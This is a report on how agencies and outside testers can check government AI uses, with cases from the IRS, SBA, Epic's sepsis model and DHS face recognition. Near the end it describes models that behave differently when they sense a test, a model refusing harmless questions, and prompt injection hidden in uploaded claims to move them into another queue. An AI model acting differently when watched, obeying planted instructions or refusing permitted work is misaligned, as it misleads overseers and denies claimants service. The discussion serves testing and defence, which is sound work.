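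An outside tester may not find the problem either. If the contract is to test "the agency's high-impact uses", the tester starts from the agency's own list and never sees a hiring tool that the agency has wrongly left off. The tester's report could be accurate about every use on the list and still give a misleading picture of the agency. This is a practical concern because some agencies reclassified uses in spring 2026, around the deadline for the minimum practices.

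The agency can avoid this by including classification in the contract's scope. It could give the tester the full use case inventory, the written determinations for every use that OMB presumes is high-impact, and a sample of case files from each of those uses. For the hiring tool, the tester would compare the officials' reasons with the AI's summaries and the applications themselves. This review should cost much less than testing the product. It might also find uses that the agency has unnecessarily classified as high-impact, which gives the agency its own reason to agree to the review.

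The agency would still decide the classification. The tester should be able to report doubts directly to the chief AI officer, who can reclassify a use at any time, and not only to the product lead, who would have to do the extra work. The tester would still miss any use left out of the inventory, unless the contract also let it compare the inventory with the agency's software purchases.

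## Evidence from statements and records

The cheapest way to start answering the four questions is to interview people and ask for files, which doesn't require access to the software. It is harder to judge how far to trust the answers, but the GAO standards that define criteria also have detailed rules for this. The current edition of these standards, known as the Yellow Book, is *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), which covers performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. A contractor testing software would not normally be conducting such an audit, but an agency can write the rules on evidence into the contract.

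### How auditors grade evidence

GAO's *Requirements*, the Yellow Book's chapter on evidence, describes three types of evidence. Auditors obtain physical evidence by directly inspecting or observing people, property or events. Documentary evidence is information that already exists, such as contracts, spreadsheets and database extracts. Testimonial evidence is what people say in interviews, focus groups or questionnaires. For the hiring tool, watching an official work through a ranking would provide physical evidence, the vendor's test report is documentary evidence, and the product lead's account is testimonial evidence.

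GAO then lists what generally makes one piece of evidence more reliable than another:

- The organisation's internal controls work well.
- The auditors examined, observed or calculated something themselves instead of getting it indirectly.
- The document is an original and not a copy.
- The people interviewed could speak freely, without fear of intimidation.
- The person interviewed is unbiased and has direct knowledge of the subject.
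- The source is a knowledgeable, credible and unbiased third party, not the management under audit or someone else with a direct interest.

GAO cautions that these contrasts are not enough on their own to show whether evidence is good. They also don't rank documents above testimony in general. An interview can help explain a record, and a record can support or contradict what someone said in an interview.

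A product lead knows the product directly but has a stake in the result, so their statements are useful but shouldn't be the only evidence. GAO says auditors who use information from officials should determine what those officials did to make sure it was reliable. If the lead says the hiring tool is 95% accurate, the tester should ask where the figure came from. It might be from a test on 500 applications, or from the vendor's sales presentation. The tester may then need to test the figure directly or find other evidence to corroborate it. Hearing the same figure from more officials doesn't necessarily corroborate it, since they may all have got it from the same presentation.

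Auditors can also ask management to confirm in writing that the information it provides is accurate and complete. This attestation makes the claim specific and gives the signer a reason to check it first. But it is still testimony, because signing a statement doesn't give anyone new knowledge of the product.

### What a product lead can and cannot tell a tester

A lead knows some things that no test of the product would reveal. The hiring tool's scores, for example, don't show whether the agency plans to interview the top 20 applicants or reject everyone who scores below 70. The tester has to know this before designing a test, because a tool that is good at finding the top 20 could be poor at sorting people near a cut-off.

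The lead is also likely to know about workarounds. For example, if the tool cuts off long applications, officials might paste each one in as two halves and average the scores. A tester who submitted those applications whole would not be testing the procedure officials use.

The lead can also tell the tester about known faults. If the lead mentions that the tool misreads military job titles, the tester can write 50 applications containing such titles to measure the problem, instead of hoping that a few turn up in a random sample. FEMA officials never documented the faults they noticed in their damage assessment model, so a reviewer who read only the files would have missed them. A lead's admission of a fault is usually good evidence, because a lead has little reason to invent one, but a claim that the product works well needs more support.

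The tester should ask about specific events that they can look up, for example "What was the last mistake you noticed, and who found it?" A general question such as "Is the tool accurate?" tends to get reassurance. The tester should put the same questions to the officials who use the tool, without the lead or their manager in the room.

Even an honest lead cannot establish some things alone, such as the tool's error rate. In the appeals example, 50 rejections were wrong, but the lead might hear only about the four that reviewers reversed, and could say in good faith that the tool had made four mistakes.

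Effects on particular groups are even harder for officials using the tool to see. If it puts forward 30% of younger applicants and 24% of equally qualified older ones, an official who handles a few cases a day will not notice the difference. To find it, someone has to count the results for each age group, which requires the applicants' ages.

The lead can't vouch for human oversight without checking it either. They can describe the rule that officials must read each application before certifying a ranking, and may have written it, but they don't know whether officials still follow it when 300 applications are waiting.

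### The inspector general's review of the IRS

A recent review of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) provides an example of statements without records to back them up. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, issued *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* on 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The inspector general's staff interviewed program managers and data scientists and compared their answers with the documentation in the IRS's AI impact assessments, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026).

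IRS managers said the agency had checked data quality, meaning whether the data behind each AI use was sound and appropriate for the job. In one of five cases, documents outlined numerous processes and procedures used in testing. The other four cases had no testing documentation.

Without records, nobody else can confirm or repeat the checks that IRS staff said they made in those four cases. An independent reviewer with only the impact assessment could not tell a careful analysis from a quick look at a spreadsheet. The interviews don't prove that the checks took place, since the staff had direct knowledge but also an obvious interest in saying yes. The missing records don't prove that the IRS skipped the tests either, because busy teams often check things without writing them up.

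Even the documented case may not meet this standard. A second person can repeat the checks from a description of the procedures, but also needs the data and the recorded output to confirm the original result.

The impact assessment is different because the required practice is to produce a document. If the document doesn't exist, the agency has not done what OMB requires, whatever its staff remember. According to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026), the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI uses. The IRS told the inspector general that it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline for the minimum practices.

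Five cases are too few to show how common the problem is at the IRS, which had 126 active AI uses in June 2025 according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the inspector general's explanation could apply widely. Managers in the unit that oversees the IRS inventory acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk. They had not made it a priority to document or standardise the checks. This admission is more persuasive than their statement that they did the checks, because it doesn't make them look good.

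The agency did have some written rules on AI. The IRS (2026) issued a formal AI governance policy on 10 February, replacing interim guidance from the previous March. Some of the checks may have come before that policy, but a tester who asked only whether the IRS had rules for AI would have been told yes and missed the gap.

Unrecorded knowledge is also lost when people leave. GAO found gaps in the documentation of IRS models that select tax returns for audit, and warned that the agency could struggle to "retain organizational knowledge", according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*. By March 2026, GAO was reporting that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support or develop new AI tools. If the data scientist who ran an unrecorded check has left, a tester may have no one to ask about it.

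The inspector general recommended that the IRS adopt standard processes for assessing data quality and document whether the data is fit for use. The IRS agreed and said it had already done both, but that claim also needs to be checked. New procedures won't recover the missing records. For any model still in use, the IRS would do better to rerun the checks than to have staff document the earlier ones from memory.

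### What agencies said and what they posted

The IRS review covered one agency in some depth. In April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline for the minimum practices, then compared the replies with the agencies' public inventories. Its reporters did not test any products, so the comparison shows only whether an agency's statements match its published records.

| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its inventory showed |
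|---|---|---|
| Labor | All required practices are in place, and any use that fell short has been paused or discontinued | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use has the proper guardrails | Monitoring protocols still in development, independent review not completed |
| State | No AI use was decommissioned | One high-impact pilot retired, and no information about an appeal process for the other two high-impact uses |
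| Veterans Affairs | It has complied | All nine risk management fields filled in for 90 deployed high-impact uses |
| GSA | It has not had to terminate any use for non-compliance | No risk levels for any use |
| EPA | It is still confirming the status of its uses | One system reclassified as not high-impact, and one deployed high-impact use that doesn't yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | No reply | Both deployed high-impact uses reclassified as not high-impact |

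The clearest conflict is between NASA's statement and its inventory. The inventory entry is probably accurate, because an agency has nothing to gain from falsely admitting that its review is unfinished. EPA's statement matches its inventory most closely, but EPA also promised the least.

The State Department's case is less clear. OMB defines a retired use as one whose development or use the agency has discontinued, which sounds much like decommissioning. The spokesperson may have meant only that the department had not shut anything down for breaking the rules. A tester could settle this with one follow-up question. The missing information about appeals is more important. As with the IRS, it doesn't show that no appeal process exists, but it leaves readers of the inventory with no process to check.

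GSA's reply is hard to interpret for another reason. An agency can truthfully say that it terminated no high-impact uses for non-compliance, but if it hasn't published which uses are high-impact, readers can't tell whether any were at risk of termination.

The form behind VA's inventory, which looks like the strongest record in the table, collects very little information. Of the nine risk management fields in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, seven are multiple choice and one is a list of options to tick. In the remaining field, the agency explains in its own words the AI's potential impacts and how it identified them. No field covers when a test took place, which version of the product was tested or what the result was. In one field, the agency reports whether it has established "sufficient" training, which leaves it to judge its own training.

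These entries in the public inventory are an agency's answers to a questionnaire, so for a tester they are closer to testimony than to documentary evidence. The Yellow Book treats survey answers as self-reported information. The entries are mainly useful as a list of specific claims to check. If VA answered that it tested a tool for reviewing colonoscopies before deploying it, a tester can ask to see that test.

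VA also retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, which exempted them from the requirements. This could be what OMB intended, since agencies must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. A tester would want to see login records from after the change to confirm that staff had stopped using the tools.

The inventory shows the reclassifications at EPA and Energy, but not whether officials then relied on the output any differently. To check that, the tester would need case files from before and after the reclassifications.

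Energy also had one of the few waivers that FedScoop found, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. According to the independent review field, the chief AI officer "has waived this minimum practice and reported such waiver to OMB". The inventory also lists the tool as not high-impact, though such a tool would not need a waiver. The department may have reclassified the tool after granting the waiver, or may have granted it as a precaution. A tester could start with the summary that the department must publish, then ask for the risk assessment behind it.

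The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither replied to FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory. The public therefore can't check whether they implemented the practices, but this is not evidence that they failed to. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people from photographs.

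### Uses that are missing from the records

All of these comparisons start from an inventory, so they can't detect a use that the agency left out. The Small Business Administration (SBA) reported in its public inventory that it had no high-impact uses, but in September 2026 its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them, as Bracken reported. The inventory was therefore weak evidence that the SBA had none.

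The inspector general also found that the inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic assistance loans. SBA managers said the pilot did not qualify as high-impact. The inspector general disagreed, noting that the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The disagreement was about how to apply OMB's definition, so the managers' close knowledge of the pilot did not settle it.

Someone outside the program could have found this omission. SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir in January, and federal contracting documents called the contract "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". Anyone comparing the inventory with a list of recent technology contracts would have had reason to ask about it.

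SBA had an earlier gap as well. The agency published no inventories from 2021 to 2024, and its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses that officials described as far from full implementation, according to MeriTalk. Yet SBA had deployed a machine-learning tool against loan fraud as early as 2021, FedScoop reported. The agency had discontinued the tool before the first inventory.

SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including new processes for collecting AI uses and identifying high-impact ones. The inspector general will close the recommendations only after seeing evidence that SBA has implemented them. An agency could sensibly treat its own product leads the same way, accepting a promise to fix something but keeping the item open until it sees proof.

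### What a contractor can do with records

When records exist, a tester can confirm that they are in the file and also check whether they are reliable. Audit literature describes reliable evidence as accurate, complete and authentic, according to Graduate School USA's *Evidence Tests, Types, and Sources in Government Auditing*. For the hiring tool, the tester would check that the reported figures are right, that nobody left out inconvenient results, and that the test happened when and how the report describes.

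Suppose the vendor's report gives the tool a score of 97% on veterans' preference. The tester asks for the raw results and receives a spreadsheet of 412 test applications. The tool handled 388 correctly and 12 incorrectly, and it crashed on the other 12. The vendor left out the crashes and divided 388 by 400. If the crashes count as failures, the score is 94%. A vendor could honestly report either figure, but the agency should know which one it is getting, particularly if its pass mark is 95%. The tester should also read some of the applications to check whether the answers marked "correct" follow the law.

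Tracing a figure to its source can show that it has no sound basis. In a report released on 18 June 2026, the Treasury inspector general also examined the chat applications that the IRS uses in collecting taxes (Glover, 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*). MeriTalk reported that the inspector general found discrepancies caused partly by calculation errors in key performance measures and partly by weak data collection. Of the 635,684 live chats in the data for 2023 and 2024, 290,181 (46%) were classified as resolved, but the auditors cautioned that the data was too poor to give precise resolution rates. The IRS could not determine whether the applications were working effectively, according to *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026).

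Dates and versions are quicker to check. The tester compares the dates on the raw output files with the date officials first used the tool, and the version in the test report with the version in use. If the vendor tested version 3.1 in January and the agency switched on version 3.2 in March, the tester needs the vendor's list of changes to judge whether the January results still apply. The record should identify the underlying model as well as the product version.

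The tester can then rerun a sample of the recorded tests. Suppose the spreadsheet has 400 results, and for 20 of them the tool does not produce the recorded output. If the tester reruns 60 tests chosen at random, there is about a 96% chance that the sample will include at least one of the 20. If only four results are wrong, the chance falls to about 48%. Rerunning a sample is therefore a good way to catch widespread errors or fabrication, but not a handful of altered results. GAO advises statistical sampling when auditors need findings that represent the whole set, and accepts a targeted selection when they know where the risks are. For the hiring tool, the tester might rerun a random sample plus every recorded test that involved a military job title.

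A mismatch doesn't always mean the record is false, because some AI products give different answers to the same input. The tester should therefore run each case several times and see whether the recorded answer is among the usual ones. If the vendor has withdrawn the version it tested, a rerun may be impossible, and the tester can only check whether the records are consistent with each other. For this reason, the contract should require the vendor to keep the inputs, outputs, settings and, where possible, the tested version for an agreed period.

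A successful rerun confirms that the vendor reported its test accurately, but not that the test was a good one. If none of the 412 applications came from a veteran with a disability, the tester can reproduce every result and still not know how the tool treats disabled veterans. Outside testers have sometimes overturned vendors' claims by running new tests of their own rather than checking the vendors' tests.

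### Records written for the reviewer

All these checks are less useful if people wrote the records mainly to satisfy whoever would read them, because such records can be accurate in every line and still omit important information.

For example, a vendor may leave out failed attempts. If a tool's results vary so much that it passes its test only one time in three, a vendor that runs the test five times has an 87% chance of getting at least one pass, which it can file as the test report. The tester could trace every figure in that report and find nothing wrong. The other four runs might still appear in system logs or in bills for computing time, so the tester should compare the number of runs recorded there with the number of reports.

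Other omissions leave less trace. A team might avoid a test because it expects the product to fail. It might deal with a fault over the phone, or complete an impact assessment after its managers have already decided to deploy. In the last case, the file would contain every document OMB requires, but the assessment would have had no effect on the decision.

There are often signs of this, such as identical wording in the assessments of very different products, a batch of documents all created in the week before a deadline, or a long series of tests with no failures. These are good reasons to examine the files more closely, but they don't prove anything improper, because agencies legitimately use templates and deadlines make people finish their paperwork.

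Records that people made for their own use generally reveal more. For the hiring tool, these would include error reports to the vendor, requests for changes, help desk messages and the notes that officials pass to new colleagues. A help desk message in which someone asks why the tool gave a retired Army accountant a zero is stronger evidence of a fault than a blank "known limitations" section is evidence that there isn't one. The tester should choose which weeks of messages to read and ask for them at short notice, so that nobody has time to edit or delete any.

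If staff learn that testers will read their error reports, they may stop writing down problems, and the agency would lose information it needs to run the product safely. An agency can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that faults the team recorded and dealt with will not count against it, but that serious faults the team knowingly kept out of the records will.

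## Evidence from testing the product

Rerunning a vendor's test can confirm that the vendor reported it accurately, but the vendor chose the questions. To learn how a product handles an agency's own work, a tester has to give it new cases and compare its answers with the right ones. This is called black-box testing because testers can do it without seeing the code or the model. The results are the best evidence for the practice of pre-deployment testing, but they can't show whether officials have enough training or whether appeals work.

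A hypothetical agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year and has bought a tool that reads each claim and puts it in one of three queues: "ready to approve", "needs more evidence" or "likely ineligible". An official makes every final decision, but spends only a few minutes on each claim in the last queue.

### Errors, cases and correct answers

The agency first decides which errors would do harm. If the tool puts a valid claim in the "likely ineligible" queue, a family could lose months of income. If it asks for a payslip that is already in the file, the claimant loses a week or two. A single accuracy figure counts both errors equally, so a new version of the tool could score better overall while wrongly flagging more valid claims. The agency therefore calls wrongly flagged valid claims "serious errors" and sets a separate limit for them.

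The agency also has to say what the error rate is a percentage of. If 80,000 of 100,000 claims are valid and the tool wrongly flags 800 of those, the rate is 0.8% of all claims but 1% of valid ones. This agency calculates the rate as a percentage of all claims.

The tester then draws cases at random from the claims the agency received over the past year, including those with blurred scans and missing pages. Leaving them out would make the tool look better than it is.

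A random sample will contain few unusual claims, such as those from people who have just left prison. The tester can deliberately add more of them, but should report those results separately, because mixing them in would distort the overall error rate.

The agency's past decisions are an imperfect answer key because officials make mistakes. If the vendor trained the tool on those decisions, the tool may repeat the mistakes, and the tester would mark them as correct. It is safer to have two experienced officials decide each claim separately, without seeing the tool's answer or the original decision, and have a third settle any disagreement. At 20 minutes each per claim, the first two would need about 670 hours in total for 1,000 claims.

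If the two officials disagree on 5% of claims, it would be hard to show that the tool's error rate is below 0.1%.

Even simple questions can have unreliable answer keys. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers dropped the groups of questions that too many people got wrong, which left 251. A further review removed 115 of these for problems such as ambiguous wording or an incorrect official answer. Questions about benefit claims are much more complicated, so their answer keys may have similar problems.

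Before anyone runs the tool on test claims, the agency should write down the pass mark, the number of claims and how it will count crashes. A tester who can keep adding claims until the result looks good will eventually pass some bad products.

### How many claims to test

If the tool makes a serious error on a fraction *p* of claims, the chance that it makes none on *n* randomly chosen claims is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a true error rate of 1%, a run of 299 claims without a serious error would happen slightly less than 5% of the time. A tester who sees such a run can say, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

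For any other error rate, the tester needs the smallest *n* that satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, this is close to 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Random claims tested, with no serious errors | Error rate supported at 95% confidence | Serious errors a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | Below 2% | 2,000 |
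| 299 | Below 1% | 1,000 |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1% | 100 |

The 95% means that if a tool's true error rate were exactly 1%, the 299-claim test would wrongly pass it about one time in 20. The chance that a tool that passed is good enough also depends on how good such tools usually are, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

The formula relies on several assumptions:

- The tester drew the claims at random from the kind of claims the tool will handle. Last year's claims may be a poor guide if the eligibility rules have changed.
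- Errors are independent of each other. If all 299 claims came from one office that uses one form, the tester has learned much less than the number suggests.
- The answer key reveals every serious error. If the officials overlook half of them, a clean run of 299 supports only a rate below 2%.
- The agency will use the version that the tester tested, with the same settings.

Requiring a perfect score can also fail good products. A tool with a true error rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the agency's 1% limit, has only a 55% chance of processing 299 claims without a serious error. With 1,000 claims, the agency could allow up to four errors and still support the conclusion that the true rate is below 1%. The same tool would then pass about 95% of the time, so a vendor with a good product also benefits from a larger test.

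If the tool makes some errors, the report should give a range as well as a single figure. Twelve errors in 1,000 claims is a rate of 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 2.1%. If an agency's limit is 1.5%, the true rate could easily be above it even though the measured rate is below it.

### Small groups of claimants

Suppose 3% of claimants need an interpreter. A random sample of 1,000 claims will include about 30 from this group. If the tool makes no serious errors on those 30, its true error rate for the group could still be about 9.5%, because a tool with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 30 claims (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, the tool would wrongly flag about 285 of the 3,000 claims the group makes each year, and its overall result could still look excellent.

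To support a rate below 1% for this group alone, the tester needs 299 of its claims. A random sample would need about 10,000 claims to include that many. The tester can check far fewer by picking 299 of the group's claims at random, adding them to the test, and giving them a 3% weight in the overall rate.

The agency should choose the groups before the test. If the tester calculates a 95% upper limit for each of 20 groups, on average one of those limits will be too low by chance. Many claim forms don't record race or disability, so the agency may need to match claims with other records, or recruit volunteers, to test for differences between such groups.

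### Epic's sepsis model

One of the best-known independent tests of a commercial AI product examined a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so the model scores patients on their risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic Systems included it in its medical records software, and hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on data from the University of Michigan's hospitals.

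The data covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, and patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random guessing would get 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

Epic's sepsis prediction model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) at the alert threshold the researchers used, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model still raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, and only 12% of those it flagged went on to have sepsis.

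Much of the gap between the two sets of figures came from how each analysis defined sepsis and when it began. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. Epic also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the clinically meaningful one. Epic's test measured how well the model agreed with doctors who already suspected sepsis, while hospitals mostly want to know whether it catches patients their doctors have missed.

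Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic replied that the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low alert threshold, and that each hospital should set a threshold to suit its staff. This advice is reasonable but a weak answer to the study, because the threshold was within Epic's recommended range and a higher one would have reduced false alarms only by missing even more patients. The AUC of 0.63 also covers all possible thresholds, so a different one would not have changed it.

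Epic also pointed out, more convincingly, that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics promptly, and that it might have helped them. Whether this possible benefit justifies the false alarms depends on how much staff time they take up, which the AUC doesn't measure.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and reported an AUC of 0.65, so Michigan's result was not a fluke.

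Epic started work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. Epic also adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Hospitals can now tune the model using data from their own past patients.

The new version did much better in a larger test, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results supported the vendor's figures.

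The four systems still got quite different results. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so most alerts were false.

The test also left out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The researchers disclosed this, but someone who read only the AUC would not know that the model had no usable score for them.

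More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025. The good results for its successor don't show how well the original works.

### Face recognition in the laboratory and on the street

NIST has tested face recognition algorithms for many years. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on large collections of photographs that the developers haven't seen. It then publishes how often each algorithm wrongly matches photographs of two different people and how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person. This is probably the best public way to compare algorithms, and an agency that is buying one should look at the results.

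The product an agency uses has other parts, though. For example, Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people. An officer from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) takes a photograph or fingerprints with a phone. The app sends them to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems search government records and return possible matches, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*. CBP uses technology from the company NEC.

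In its January 2026 entry in that inventory, ICE reported that the app became operational on 20 May 2025 and listed pre-deployment testing as "in-progress". ICE also reported that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the AI models, and referred readers to CBP's entry. CBP or NEC may have tested the models thoroughly, but a test of the algorithms alone would not cover the use case, which is ICE officers photographing people in the field.

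The entry may be out of date. The department posted a new inventory in July and generally filled in the risk management sections for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

Even an excellent NIST score for NEC's algorithm would leave a lot unknown about the app, partly because of the quality of the photographs. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that NIST has said border crossing photos "present challenges for face recognition" compared with photos taken in controlled conditions. Pictures of people on a street at night, who may be turning away from the phone, are likely to be even harder.

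The number of false matches also depends on the size of the database. The app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026). If an algorithm wrongly matched only one in a billion pairs of strangers, a search of all those images would still produce about one false match on average. The app may search a smaller set. A stricter matching threshold would reduce false matches but miss more true ones. Some of the people officers photograph won't be in the database, so the correct result for them is "no match". A test that uses only people with a photograph on file can't check whether the app gives that result.

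In at least one known case, the app returned two different wrong names for the same detained woman, according to a CBP official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. This proves that the error can happen but not how often. Officers had used the app more than 100,000 times, by one estimate in a WIRED article quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*. If one in 1,000 of those searches returned the wrong person, that would be about 100 misidentifications.

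A tester could measure the rate by recruiting volunteers whose identities are known, some with photographs in the database and some without. Officers would photograph them with the phones they normally carry, outdoors and in poor light. To support a claim that the false match rate is below 0.1% for people who aren't in the database, the test would need 2,995 volunteers from that group and no false matches. This would be expensive, but it would involve far fewer searches than the 100,000 done in real use. The tester would also have to watch what officers do with a match, since ICE has called the app's results "definitive", according to 404 Media.

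### Products built on language models

Language models add some problems that older software mostly doesn't have. Suppose the benefits tool uses one to read claims and write a letter explaining each decision.

As with the hiring tool, one risk is that the model was trained on the test questions. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) lists this among the limitations of benchmarks. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private for this reason. Benefit claims are already private, which helps, but if the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every test claim and could train the next version on it. The tester should keep the correct answers off those servers and draw new claims for each round. If the tool does much better on old test claims than on new ones of similar difficulty, it has probably memorised some of them.

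The tool may also give different answers to the same claim. Kelly and colleagues arranged their questions in groups of four close variants and gave each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. From the same data, the researchers estimated that these five would get all four variants right four times in a row 86% of the time on average. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on this stricter measure. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

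The benefits tool handles each claim once, so its single-try error rate predicts the number of serious errors in a year, and the stricter score should not replace it. But consistency matters for fairness, because two people with the same circumstances shouldn't end up in different queues. The tester could run each of 1,000 claims five times and report both the average error rate and the share of claims that changed queue. It could also reorder the documents in a claim or change the claimant's name, neither of which should affect the result.

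Those 5,000 runs count as 1,000 claims in the sample-size formula, because the five runs on each claim are not independent.

Results like these also depend on how the tester picked the questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so their figures don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. An agency that tested only claims known to be difficult for the tool would also overstate how often it fails.

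Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 81% on the stricter measure when the researchers set it to reason at length and 63% when they set it to reason briefly. Longer reasoning usually costs more, so an agency might test the tool with long reasoning and then switch to the cheaper setting.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its tries, even though the questions were harmless, and the researchers counted each refusal as a failure. A claim that describes domestic violence might trigger a refusal in the benefits tool. If the tool drops the claim without telling anyone, the agency should count that as a serious error.

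#### AI graders

A simple program can check whether a claim is in the right queue, but it can't judge the letters. Testers often use another AI model for this, because it can grade thousands of letters in an hour. The grader can make mistakes, and if it comes from the same developer as the tool, it may be wrong in the same ways.

Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade answers and a competitor's model, Claude Fable 5.2, to check the ones Gemini marked wrong. Only 3% of those looked like they might be right. This suggests that the grader was seldom too harsh, but the check did not cover answers marked correct, so it can't show whether the grader was too lenient.

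Leniency in the AI grader is the bigger danger for the benefits agency, since an approved letter with the wrong appeal deadline could cause someone to lose their chance to appeal. The tester should have officials grade a random sample of the letters that the AI approved, without telling them its verdict. If they find errors in six out of 200, the AI is missing errors in roughly 1% to 6% of the letters it approves. The agency can then decide whether that rate is acceptable or whether people need to grade more of the letters.

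#### Models that recognise a test

Language models can sometimes tell that an input comes from a test, and may behave differently when they do. Ordinary software has done this too. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model can do this without being programmed to. Its training data includes many examples of tests, and it may have learned to be especially careful in situations that look like one.

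If a model can tell that it's being tested, this is probably a minor problem for a tool that sorts claims, because knowing about the test won't help the model read a blurred form. It is more serious when testers are checking whether a model will follow a rule that it could break, such as not looking up the records of people who have no claim. The model might obey that rule in every test and still break it in normal use.

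A tester can make it harder for the model to recognise a test by using real claims with changed personal details instead of invented ones about "John Doe" of "123 Main Street". It can also mix test claims into the normal queue, as long as the agency makes sure nobody gets paid or refused because of them. The tester can also run the same cases twice, once with a note that they are part of a test, and see whether the model behaves differently. If it does, the ordinary test results are less trustworthy. Finding no difference doesn't rule out a problem, because the model may have recognised the test both times.

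### Deliberate attacks

A random sample of past claims shows how well the tool handles claims from people who are not trying to fool it. Once claimants know that software reads their claims, some will adapt. Job applicants already rework their resumes to suit AI screening tools, according to FedScoop. A dishonest claimant could go further and hide text in an uploaded document that instructs the model to mark the claim as ready to approve. If the agency had no such tool last year, claims from that year contain no such attempts.

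Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, fills this gap. For the benefits tool, the red team might try to use hidden instructions to move a claim to a different queue, get the tool to reveal another claimant's records, or alter a file through the tool's connection to the claims database. The same contract should also cover conventional security testing, because an attacker who steals an official's password doesn't need to trick the model.

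A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the vendor can usually reproduce the attack and try to fix the weakness. But the number of successful attacks isn't an error rate. If the team succeeds in 40 of 500 attempts, that doesn't mean 8% of claims are at risk, because the team chose its attempts to make the product fail.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence. The sample-size formula doesn't apply, because attackers look for a method that works and then use it repeatedly, rather than picking methods at random. A team that finds nothing in two weeks may have been unskilled, short of time or unaware of a technique that someone publishes a month later. It should report how many hours it spent, what it tried, which version it attacked and how much access it had.

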